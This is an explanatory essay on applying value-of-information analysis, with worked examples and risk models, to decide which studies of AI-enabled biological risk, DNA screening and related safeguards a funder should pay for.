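# Value-of-information analysis for choosing which studies of AI-enabled biological risk to fund

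## The dispute over AI and biological risk, and the decisions that depend on it

Value-of-information analysis estimates how much it is worth to learn something before making a decision. A funder can use it to choose between studies of AI-enabled biological risk, which is the risk that AI systems help someone cause a serious outbreak of disease, either deliberately, by making and releasing a pathogen, or accidentally, during legitimate research. Specialists disagree about how much AI adds to the risk of such an outbreak. In 80,000 Hours' *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?*, published in 2024, more than a dozen of them spoke anonymously. They generally agreed that AI brought new dangers but disagreed about how large and how near those dangers were. Two years later, The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reported that David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, still saw no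 scientific consensus on the level of risk.

### How AI could raise the risk

Most of the public argument concerns large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them on a lot of scientific text, and users can ask them to explain a method, plan an experiment or work out why one failed. Until recently, a person who wanted that kind of help needed a colleague or supervisor, who might have asked why they wanted it.

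Biological design tools are more specialised models, trained on protein or DNA sequences instead of words. Researchers use them to predict what a sequence will do or to generate new sequences, mostly in the search for medicines and vaccines. Someone could in principle use the same ability to make a pathogen more dangerous. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. They also report that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish with laboratory confirmation.

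Agents are language models that can use other software, and sometimes laboratory equipment, to carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Chan and colleagues describe three laboratory checks in which scripts from an OpenAI model directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA with the expected sequence. An agent could also run a design tool for someone who would not know how to use it alone, which is one reason testing each model separately may miss part of the risk.

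The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable of more than 50 specialists, who described the overall concern in terms of a floor and a ceiling. Language models may lower the barrier for people who could do little before (the floor), and design tools may raise the limit of what skilled people can attempt (the ceiling). A study of one effect may provide little evidence about the other.

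### Uplift, and why its size is in dispute

The central quantity is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the internet alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues use the same comparison in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. A correct and alarming answer from a model therefore provides no uplift if the same person would have found it as quickly with a search engine.

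Uplift also depends on who uses the AI. Novices have little or no training in biology, experts work in the relevant field, and many people fall in between. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the replies. An expert would mostly gain speed and breadth. A state programme might gain little in relative terms but still become more dangerous in absolute terms, because it already has the staff and equipment to use a small improvement.

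Much of the disagreement is about what happens in the wet lab, where people handle biological materials. Success there depends partly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. For example, an experienced cook can see that a sauce is about to split, and a recipe conveys only some of that skill.

People who are worried about the risk point to how fast the knowledge barrier is falling. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on portions of a laboratory troubleshooting test, while the latest models score between 55% and 61%. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, the heads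 of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 warning of a real possibility that knowledge barriers "will meaningfully erode". People can hold this view without believing that a novice could succeed today, because models improve every few months, people with a biology degree may benefit before novices do, and even a small rise in the number of capable people is serious if one success could kill a very large number of people.

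Sceptics reply that knowledge was never the main obstacle. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a working virus takes much more than putting genetic material into cells. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* discusses the team's randomised wet-lab trial with mid-2025 models, which found no significant uplift for novices on its most demanding measure. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, sees a paradox in the idea of uplift, because a user who needs the model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. Even experts had this problem in Anthropic's own tests, where people with doctorates worked faster and wrote better protocols with its models than with the internet alone, but every protocol contained an error that would have made the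 experiment fail.

These positions are closer than they sound, and much of the remaining disagreement is about why novices fail. A better chatbot may not help much if they lack tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from hands-on practice, but the next model could remove the obstacle if they fail because the chatbot misled them. Some evidence now supports the second explanation. SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biological tests for AI, and the think tank RAND read the transcripts of the Active Site trial and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS* (November 2026). This weakens the sceptical reading of the trial, though it does not show how novices would have done with correct advice.

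No experiment can fully settle the dispute. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, told The Irish Times that researchers cannot test the process end to end, because that would mean having someone build a weapon. Both sides therefore extrapolate from tests that use harmless substitutes or cover separate stages, and they disagree about how well those results apply to building a real weapon.

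### The decisions a study could change

A finding has no practical value if everyone would have acted the same way without it, even if it interests specialists. Four groups of decisions are open at the end of 2026.

| Decision | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Which safeguards to put on a model, and whom to give access | The AI developer | At each major release, often several times a year |
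| Whether to publish a model's weights | Developers of open language models, and the mostly academic builders of design tools | Once per model, with no way to take it back |
| Which orders for synthetic DNA suppliers must screen | The White House and federal agencies for buyers with federal money, Congress for everyone else | Phase-in until October 2027, with possible legislation from early 2027 |
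| How much to spend on biodefence, and on what | National governments and legislatures, and some charitable funders | Each budget round |

#### Safeguards and release

The large developers attach safeguards to capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they expect to need stronger protection. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. According to the wording reproduced in *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic used to describe CB-2 in terms of help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but under version 3.3 of its policy, the test is whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout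 the development of a novel weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it reads like a higher bar, and a study designed around the old wording might not show whether a model meets the new one.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to CB-1 is the High level in its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High if it can give novices with a basic relevant background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Most uplift studies use a later baseline, comparing AI with today's internet. A trial could therefore find no uplift over today's internet even though the model meets OpenAI's definition.

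Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training. Anthropic now routinely assumes that its models reach the lower threshold, CB-1. In July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and it later gave the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections. There is more doubt about CB-2. The June 2026 system card *Claude Fable 5* concludes that Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable model, fell short of CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and adds that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, fell short of CB-2. MCNAIR's outside review, *Review of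 the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that this conclusion depends heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human labour.

Another trial showing that novices get some help would probably not change Anthropic's precautions, because the company already acts as if they do. A reassuring trial might, because the precautions burden legitimate scientists. The Irish Times reports that Fable, the company's leading public model, passes most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model. For CB-2, the useful evidence would come from experts, and a result in either direction could matter.

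Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has put less weight on whether a model crosses each threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's evaluations of an earlier Mythos model. This makes it harder for an outside funder to predict which result would change that assessment.

#### Publishing the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can no longer watch for misuse, refuse a request or withdraw access. A late warning is therefore much less useful when others have copies of the weights than when the model stays on its developer's servers.

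Developers differ in how they limit misuse of their models, and the limits do not seem to depend on how dangerous a model is. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading biological tools. Of those classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source, and the analysts found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely people could get it. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data, but another group later restored part of the missing ability. Limiting misuse of language models depends partly on China, whose AI industry is more open and so harder to govern through safeguards on the models themselves, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

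Chan and colleagues complain that developers and policymakers have not set clear, consistently applied boundaries for dangerous capabilities. Without such boundaries, even an excellent study of an open model may change nothing, because nobody has said what result would count against publishing the model.

#### Rules on synthetic DNA

A design on a computer can do harm only after someone turns it into physical material. Laboratories commonly order DNA from commercial suppliers or print it on a benchtop machine. A supplier can screen an order by comparing it with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. The US government first issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010. A 2024 framework tied screening to federal research funding, but a May 2025 executive order required agencies to revise or replace it, and the replacement came 15 months late.

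The new US policy on DNA screening arrived on 5 November 2026, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies. Violators can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

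Private laboratories and companies fall outside the policy, and a future administration can revise it. Drew Endy of Stanford, one of the biosecurity specialists whose reactions the journal *Science* gathered, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get the money for its new duties (王 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the rest of the market. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants lawmakers to merge them and pass the combined bill early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins 2026) compares the American effort with those of Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

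A better estimate of AI uplift probably wouldn't change the basic choice of whether to require screening. The signatories of the June letter (GEN, *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*) hold widely differing views on AI policy but agree that screening should be mandatory. Suppliers want it too. Gammack, who works in the industry, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a firm that skips screening can win orders from one that screens properly. How well screening works and how strict the standards should be are still unsettled. NIST has to write those standards during the phase-in, and the policy guarantees a review only once every four years, so results from a test of screening software could be worth far more in the spring of 2027 than two years later.

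#### Spending on biodefence

Biodefence here means measures that limit the damage once prevention has failed, such as detection, vaccines, protective equipment and hospitals that can cope. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, another of the specialists whose views 王 reports, considers DNA screening necessary but only one of many tools. She would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, whether the next pandemic is natural or man-made.

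Such measures also help against natural outbreaks, so part of the case for them does not depend on AI. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable called this kind of capacity "no-regret". But budgets are limited, and not every measure works. BioWatch, a US programme to detect the release of biological agents in cities, raised so many false alarms, often from naturally occurring microbes, that the people who had to respond to them stopped trusting it. Evidence that AI had sharply raised the chance of an attack could justify spending more or funding a different mix of measures. That evidence would first have to reach an office able to act on it, and the roundtable found that responsibility was scattered across agencies and the private sector.

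### The funder's question

Governments, AI companies and charities all fund research in this area, sometimes with quite specific aims. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written by staff at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets out their aims for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. A funder with those aims has more obvious uses for a test of suppliers than for a trial with novices. A developer unsure whether its next model crosses the CB-2 threshold would rank the trial higher.

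The candidate studies also differ widely in price and speed. Jasper Götting, head of AI research at SecureBio, told The Irish Times that detecting a jump in biological capability would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments", whereas a set of written questions can score a new model quickly. The cheap study may be too unlike laboratory work to persuade anyone, and the expensive study's results may arrive after the decision. Some findings would be dangerous to publish. The question for a funder with a fixed budget is which study would improve these decisions most for its cost.

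## How the value of a study is calculated

Value-of-information analysis puts very different studies on a common scale. It estimates how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if someone ran the study first instead of deciding now.

### Origins in business and medicine

The method comes from business statistics. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out how much it is worth paying to test something before acting, for example by inspecting a sample of parts before accepting a whole delivery. The benefits of a better decision and the costs of the research must be in the same unit, but that unit need not be money. The director of a clinic who is choosing between two drugs might count patients cured, and could count the cost of an experiment in the same way, by its effect on the patients who take part.

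Raiffa and Schlaifer also complained that statisticians treated conventional thresholds such as 0.05 with "superstitious awe" and gave only lip service to the consequences of each choice. The complaint applies to trials of AI uplift, because a trial that finds no statistically significant uplift can still shift the probabilities enough to change a sensible person's decision, and a highly significant result can leave the decision unchanged.

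Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* followed in 1966. The same question came up in Cold War intelligence. Oldham's *A Value for Information* described a way to judge whether knowing the exact number of Soviet long-range missiles was worth more than knowing the exact number of Soviet interceptors.

The most detailed guidance now comes from medicine. Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020) wrote *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* for a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, and Rothery, Strong and colleagues (2020) supplied the formulas and algorithms in *Value of Information Analytical Methods*. Fenwick and colleagues credit Karl Claxton and David Meltzer with formalising the approach for medical research priorities, in articles published in 1999 and 2001. The title of Claxton's article, *The irrelevance of inference*, is close to Raiffa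 and Schlaifer's complaint.

Britain and the United States have both run pilot projects, but adoption of such methods has been slow, according to *A Step Closer to Better Research Prioritization* (2020), the editorial that accompanied the two reports. Fenwick and colleagues partly attribute this to a perception that the analysis is complex, is hard to interpret and leaves out important uncertainties. Those worries are more serious in biosecurity, which has fewer trials and records to draw on.

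### A worked example

In this invented example, a government is deciding whether to require a safeguard that would cost $50 million over the coming year. The safeguard would avert expected losses of $150 million that year if AI raises the risk of an outbreak a lot, and $10 million if AI does not. The government thinks the probability that AI raises the risk a lot is 0.2.

| Option | Net benefit if AI raises the risk a lot (probability 0.2) | Net benefit if it does not (probability 0.8) | Average |
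|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the safeguard | 150 − 50 = 100 | 10 − 50 = −40 | −12 |
| Do not adopt it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adopting the safeguard would lose 12 on average, so without a study the government does not adopt it.

#### Perfect information

Suppose the government could find out for certain, before deciding, whether AI raises the risk a lot. It would adopt the safeguard and gain 100 if so, and do nothing if not. The probability of gaining 100 is 0.2, so the decision is now worth 20 on average instead of 0. This difference is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the value of learning every uncertain quantity exactly. No study can be worth more than 20 to this decision, so a funder can turn down any proposal that costs more than that, whatever its design.

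In a slightly simplified version of Rothery and colleagues' notation, the formula is:

EVPI = E(max U) − max E(U)

U is the net benefit, which depends on the option chosen and on the uncertain quantities. E means the probability-weighted average over all the possibilities, and max means taking the best option. So E(max U) is the average net benefit for someone who learns the truth and then chooses, and max E(U) is the best average net benefit for someone who has to choose before learning it.

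The expected loss from the government's current choice, to do without the safeguard, gives the same number. That choice has a 0.2 probability of being wrong, and if it is wrong the government forgoes a benefit of 100, so the expected loss is 20. Raiffa and Schlaifer call the forgone benefit an opportunity loss, or regret.

#### An imperfect study

Real studies make mistakes. Suppose that one would raise an alarm 80% of the time if AI does raise the risk a lot, and 10% of the time if it does not. Before paying for the study, the government can work out what it would do after each result:

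1. The probability of a correct alarm is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the probability of a false one is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The total probability of an alarm is 0.24.
2. After an alarm, the probability that AI raises the risk a lot is 0.16 ÷ 0.24, or two thirds. The safeguard is then worth about 53.3 on average, so the government adopts it.
3. Without an alarm, that probability falls to about 5%. The safeguard would lose about 33 on average, so the government does not adopt it.
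4. The study therefore gives a 0.24 probability of gaining 53.3, which is worth 12.8.

This is the expected value of sample information (EVSI), the value of a particular imperfect study, averaged over the results it might give:

EVSI = E(max E(U | X)) − max E(U)

X is the study's result, and the vertical bar means "given". For each possible result, the decision-maker updates the probabilities and picks the option that now looks best. The formula averages the values of those choices over all possible results and subtracts the value of the decision without the study. Here the study's value is 64% of the EVPI.

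*Value of Imperfect Information* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) illustrates the same calculation with a rain forecast. Carrying an umbrella costs 5 dollars, going without one in the rain costs 50 dollars, and the chance of rain is 30%. A forecast that correctly predicts rain on 90% of rainy days and wrongly predicts it on 20% of dry days is worth 1.45 dollars, about 41% of the value of a perfect forecast (the EVPI). Doss-Gollin adds that the value of an imperfect forecast always lies between zero and the EVPI.

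That result assumes people know how accurate the forecast is. Suppose the government believes its study raises false alarms 10% of the time, but the real rate is above 50%. It would then adopt the safeguard unnecessarily so often that its decisions would be worse on average than with no study. This could happen with a test that nearly any capable AI model would trigger.

#### Net value

The net value of a study is what remains after subtracting everything it costs:

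Net value = EVSI − cost of the study − loss from delay − expected harm from its findings

If the study costs 1.9, causes no delay and produces nothing dangerous, its net value is 12.8 − 1.9 = 10.9. Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract only the cost of the experiment. Rothery and colleagues also subtract what patients lose if they receive the worse treatment while a trial runs. A study of biological risk may need a further deduction because its findings could help an attacker.

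A more accurate study can have a lower net value than a cheaper one. For example, a larger trial might raise an alarm 95% of the time when it should and only 2% of the time when it should not. Its EVSI is 18.4, but if it costs 10, its net value is 8.4, less than the cheaper study's 10.9. Rothery and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for choosing the size and length of a trial.

The loss from delay depends on what happens during the wait. If the study takes three months of the year, its result can improve only the remaining nine, so it is worth 9.6 instead of 12.8. The loss can be much larger if waiting delays a useful safeguard. Suppose the government thought there was a 50% chance that AI raises the risk a lot. The safeguard would then be worth 30 a year on average and the study only 8. Leaving the safeguard off for six months to wait for the result would lose 15.

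*Sequential Decisions* states a theorem that when evidence is free and might change a decision, it is strictly better to get the evidence before deciding. Evidence is not free in this sense if waiting for it leaves people unprotected, so the theorem does not apply in that case.

Often the government could adopt the safeguard at once and drop it later if the study is reassuring. Fenwick and colleagues discuss the medical equivalent, in which a health service pays for a treatment while research continues. They find this less attractive when much of the spending is irrecoverable. For the same reason, a study is more useful before a developer publishes a model's weights than before it adds a filter, because the developer can remove the filter later but cannot take back the weights.

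### Choosing which unknown to study

Real decisions depend on many uncertain quantities, and a funder wants to know which to investigate. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the value of learning one chosen quantity exactly while the others stay uncertain. With φ for the chosen quantity, the formula is:

EVPPI = E(max E(U | φ)) − max E(U)

This is the EVSI formula with exact knowledge of φ in place of a study's result. The EVPPI is therefore an upper limit on the value of any study that provides information only about φ, as Rothery and colleagues point out.

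To see how this works, add a second unknown to the invented example. The government is now also unsure whether the safeguard works. With probability 0.5 it works, and averts 300 if AI raises the risk a lot and 20 if not. Otherwise it averts nothing. The averages are still 150 and 10, so without a study the government still does not adopt the safeguard. There are now three values to calculate:

- Learning only whether AI raises the risk a lot is worth 20, as before.
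- Learning only whether the safeguard works is worth 13. If it works, it averts 76 on average for a cost of 50, and there is a 0.5 probability of gaining that 26.
- Learning both is worth 25. Adoption pays only if AI raises the risk a lot and the safeguard works, which has probability 0.1 and brings a gain of 250.

The separate values add up to 33, more than the 25 for learning both, because either piece of information would prevent some of the same mistakes, so a funder who added the separate values would overpay.

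Two pieces of information can also be worth more together than separately. If the safeguard costs 160 instead of 50, learning only about AI or only whether the safeguard works is worth nothing, because the remaining doubt is enough to deter the government from paying for the safeguard. Learning both is worth 14. A funder who scored an uplift trial and a test of the safeguard one at a time would reject both, even though together they might be a good investment. Fenwick and colleagues warn that the EVPPIs of individual quantities usually do not sum to the EVPPI of the group, and they recommend calculating a single EVPPI for all the quantities that a study would inform.

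Models with dozens of unknowns need a computer. The program draws a value for every uncertain quantity, calculates the net benefit of each option, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The option with the highest average net benefit is the best one on current knowledge. Someone with perfect information would choose the best option in each draw, and the EVPI is the average net benefit of those choices minus the average for the option that is best on current knowledge. To find an EVPPI, the program fixes one quantity at a drawn value, varies the rest to find the best option, and repeats this for other values of that quantity. For an EVSI, it simulates possible study results and updates the probabilities after each.

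Fenwick and colleagues illustrate the EVPI calculation with five draws for three medical treatments. Treatment Y has the highest average, 13 units of health, and picking the best treatment in each draw gives an average of 15. The EVPI is therefore 2 units per patient. A doctor who prescribes Y has a 60% chance of being wrong, because another treatment is better in three of the five draws, but the loss averages only 2 units across all five.

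The value of a finding also grows with the number of decisions it informs. In the medical example, 100 patients a year would benefit for five years. After discounting, the total is 943 units of health, or about $47 million at $50,000 a unit. Research that costs more than this is not worth doing. The total is sensitive to the number of years assumed, and Fenwick and colleagues see no clear justification for the 10 to 20 years used in many published analyses. A period that long would be even harder to justify for a finding about an AI model that its developer may replace within months.

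The calculation also depends on which unknowns the analyst includes. Analysts sometimes leave out a quantity because they have no data on it, but Fenwick and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming its value is known exactly. If a model of bioterrorism contains a fixed guess for the number of people who would attempt an attack, research on that number will appear worthless, however poor the guess. It is better to give the number a wide range, based on expert judgement if there is nothing else. Marx (2026), in *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling*, tried calculating EVPPI for a biological risk model with ranges supplied by a language model, but advises against basing decisions on the results.

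### Why some studies are worth nothing

If the safeguard in the simple example cost 5 instead of 50, it would bring a net gain of 145 when AI raises the risk a lot and 5 when it does not. The government would adopt it either way, so even perfect information about AI would be worth nothing to this decision. The basic choice of whether to require DNA screening, which already has wide support, seems roughly similar.

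With the cost back at 50, the value of information depends heavily on the prior, which is the probability the government starts with:

| Prior probability that AI raises the risk a lot | Choice without a study | EVPI | EVSI of the 80%/10% study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Do not adopt | 2 | 0 |
| 0.10 | Do not adopt | 10 | 4.4 |
| 0.20 | Do not adopt | 20 | 12.8 |
| About 0.29 | Either | 28.6 | 20 |
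| 0.50 | Adopt | 20 | 8 |
| 0.70 | Adopt | 12 | 0 |
| 0.90 | Adopt | 4 | 0 |

The EVPI peaks at a probability of about 0.29, where adopting the safeguard and doing without it are equally good on average. Uncertainty about AI is greatest at 0.5, but information is worth less there because the safeguard is already clearly worthwhile. Doss-Gollin makes the same point about forecasts, which are most valuable when the decision is nearly balanced. Fenwick and colleagues note that even a very uncertain quantity is not worth studying if it does not affect the choice.

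A government that starts at 0.02 would raise its estimate to about 0.14 after an alarm, still below the 0.29 threshold for acting. One that starts at 0.70 would lower its estimate to about 0.34 after a reassuring result and would keep the safeguard. Because the study would change neither government's decision, both could correctly decline to pay for it, even though it addresses what they disagree about. The study would look more valuable under the approach used in some forecasting research, which values evidence by how far it changes people's beliefs.

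The decision-maker's starting probability matters to an outside funder, who usually does not make the final decision. A foundation might put the probability at 0.20 and value the study at 12.8, but if the agency in charge starts at 0.02, the study will not change policy and the foundation's money is wasted. The foundation would need a more accurate study or a different agency.

Decision-makers may not act on even a convincing result. Fenwick and colleagues explain that the standard calculation assumes that practice follows the evidence, and that in medicine it often does not. In the invented example, if there were a 25% chance that the government would act on an alarm, the EVSI would fall from 12.8 to 3.2, and the net value after the cost of 1.9 would be 1.3. If the chance were below about 15%, the study would not be worth its cost. A funder could sometimes do more good by getting a developer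 or agency to commit in advance to what it would do after each result than by paying for a larger trial.

### Rare catastrophes

The invented example took expected losses of 150 and 10 as given. For a rare catastrophe, each figure is the amount by which the safeguard lowers the chance of the event, multiplied by the damage the event would do, and nobody can measure either number well. The 150 might come from a catastrophe that would cost 150 billion dollars and a safeguard that lowers its probability by 1 in 1,000 a year. For the same catastrophe, the 10 would mean a reduction of 1 in 15,000 a year. No record of past events is long enough to check either probability.

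The results depend heavily on the size of the loss. If the catastrophe would cost less than 50 billion dollars, the safeguard is not worth adopting even if AI raises the risk a lot. If it would cost more than 750 billion, the safeguard is worth adopting even if AI does not. In either case, perfect information about AI is worth nothing to this decision. At 10 million dollars per death, a round number for illustration, 750 billion corresponds to 75,000 deaths. Many people who worry about engineered pandemics have far more deaths than that in mind, so they should conclude that the government ought to adopt this safeguard without waiting for a study.

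Funders may still have good reason to fund research. If the catastrophe would cost 1.5 trillion dollars, a stricter safeguard that is equally effective but costs ten times as much would have the same cost relative to its benefit as the original one, and the same study would be worth 128 instead of 12.8. Higher stakes can therefore make it worth studying an expensive safeguard even when the decision about a cheap one is obvious. An analysis that includes only one safeguard can miss this. Raiffa and Schlaifer accepted that people choose which options to analyse by intuition, so a funder should check that the list includes some costly ones.

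Rothery and colleagues present the method for a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about the average result, but many people would pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster. The model may also be wrong. Rothery and colleagues observe that analysts often ignore this possibility, which is equivalent to assuming that the model is perfect. And no analysis can include a danger that nobody has thought of. A critic could reasonably say that a precise figure for the value of a biosecurity study mostly reflects its author's assumptions about the worst case.

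The best reply, I think, is to stop asking for a single figure.

Analysts can calculate the value under a range of assumptions and report all the results. Rothery and colleagues list this kind of scenario analysis as one way to handle doubts about a model's structure.

Funders can also calculate break-even values, the points at which the recommendation would change. With a loss of 150 billion dollars, the study that costs 1.9 is worth its price for any prior between about 7% and 61%, so a funder who says 10% and another who says 50% can agree to pay for it without agreeing on the prior. With the prior fixed at 20%, the study is worth its price if the catastrophe would cost between about 84 and 410 billion dollars. That range is narrow compared with the disagreement about how bad a pandemic could be, so the two funders should spend more of their time on the loss than on the prior. They should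 also vary both together, because the range of priors that justifies the study changes with the loss.

A funder can sometimes compare the value of two studies without estimating the prior or the loss. If one study catches more of the real dangers than the other and raises fewer false alarms, it is worth at least as much for every prior and every loss. The funder then only has to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies the extra cost.

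Robust decision methods look for a choice that does tolerably well across all the plausible assumptions, instead of the best choice on average. One version minimises the largest regret. In the original example, without a study, the largest regret is 40 if the safeguard is adopted and 100 if it is not. Paying for the study and following its result has an average regret, including the study's cost, of about 22 if AI raises the risk a lot and about 6 if it does not. The study is therefore the best option under this rule, which doesn't require a probability that AI raises the risk.

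The result still depends on the worst case, though. If someone adds a scenario in which the safeguard averts losses of 10,000, the losses from missing the danger 20% of the time become very large, and the best choice under this method is to adopt the safeguard at once and skip the study. People who cannot agree on a probability for that scenario would still have to agree on whether it is plausible enough to include.

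## Risk models and the unknowns that matter most

Estimates of the losses a safeguard would avert come from a risk model, which splits a catastrophe into factors that people can estimate separately. In the simplest version, the expected loss each year is the number of people who try to cause an outbreak, multiplied by their chance of success and the harm each success would do. Splitting the loss this way lets a funder calculate an EVPPI for each factor (the value of learning that factor exactly) and see which is worth studying, although it doesn't make the loss any less uncertain.

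### From test results to estimates of risk

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, describes a general six-step method for building risk models. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into factors and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick indicators of what an AI system can do, usually benchmark scores, and ask experts how each factor would change if a system could do tasks up to a given difficulty. Finally, a simulation combines the factors into a range of possible losses.

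Analysts have to decide how finely to split the factors. Small factors are easier to estimate and to match with a test. But Murray and colleagues point out that experts estimating a narrow step may each imagine a different route, and the combined figure may then not correspond to any coherent attack.

So far SaferAI has mostly applied the method to cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that nine experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario. The team also tried using language models as estimators, and one expert checked their answers for implausible values. In a separate check on the baseline figures, Murray and colleagues deliberately replaced three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer with false ones, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in a field with many past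 incidents to compare against. Biology has very few, although the lack of recent attacks puts an upper limit on the risk.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, outlines another main approach, which uses a Bayesian network to set thresholds for acceptable risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events linked to it.

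### Righetti's model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a model specifically for biology. In his scenario, one person or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, makes and releases a virus that kills more than 10,000 people. He chose such attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to make a difference. The model leaves out states and larger groups, so he suggests treating its results as a lower bound on the total risk.

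Three barriers make success unlikely: identifying a pathogen that could cause an epidemic, doing the laboratory work, and handling practical matters such as getting materials and avoiding detection. For each barrier, Righetti proposes a test result that would suggest AI had lowered it. For the laboratory work, that result is a randomised trial in which AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics who can make a known virus.

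The model multiplies six factors, with separate estimates for people with laboratory PhDs in biology, science graduates and everyone else. These are the estimates for science graduates without help from AI:

| Factor | Estimate (90% range) | Righetti's rating of the evidence | What might narrow the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 20 million (10 to 40 million) | High | Existing statistics |
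| Share who could do the laboratory work | 1% (0.1% to 4%) | Low | Wet-lab trials |
| Share of those who would manage the practical side | 26% (10% to 70%) | Medium | Trials of planning, tests of DNA screening |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million (0.003 to 0.3) | Low | Perhaps secret government records |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 20% (10% to 40%) | Low | Little that would be safe to do |
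| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) | High | Records of natural pandemics |

Across all three groups, Righetti puts the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI passed both the laboratory and the practical tests and nobody added safeguards, the chance would rise to about 1% a year, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and he values the increase at about $100 billion. If AI also helped attackers find new pathogens, expected deaths would reach about 52,000 a year, mostly because he assumes the average epidemic would then kill 10 million people instead of 2.5 million.

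Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Their median estimates were a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had already read Righetti's draft and its estimates. Their uncertainty grew over the steps of the model, with the typical range covering a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people and about 1,000 for expected deaths.

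#### How much a trial would settle

Multiplying Righetti's central values gives an annual risk of about 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it, close to his simulated results. Changing only the laboratory success rate of science graduates, which his proposed trial would measure, raises the risk to about 0.47%. This change accounts for roughly a third of the total increase. The rest depends on two of his judgements that even a perfect trial would not test: that AI would also help the other two groups, and that people without a PhD would be twice as likely to try if they expected to succeed.

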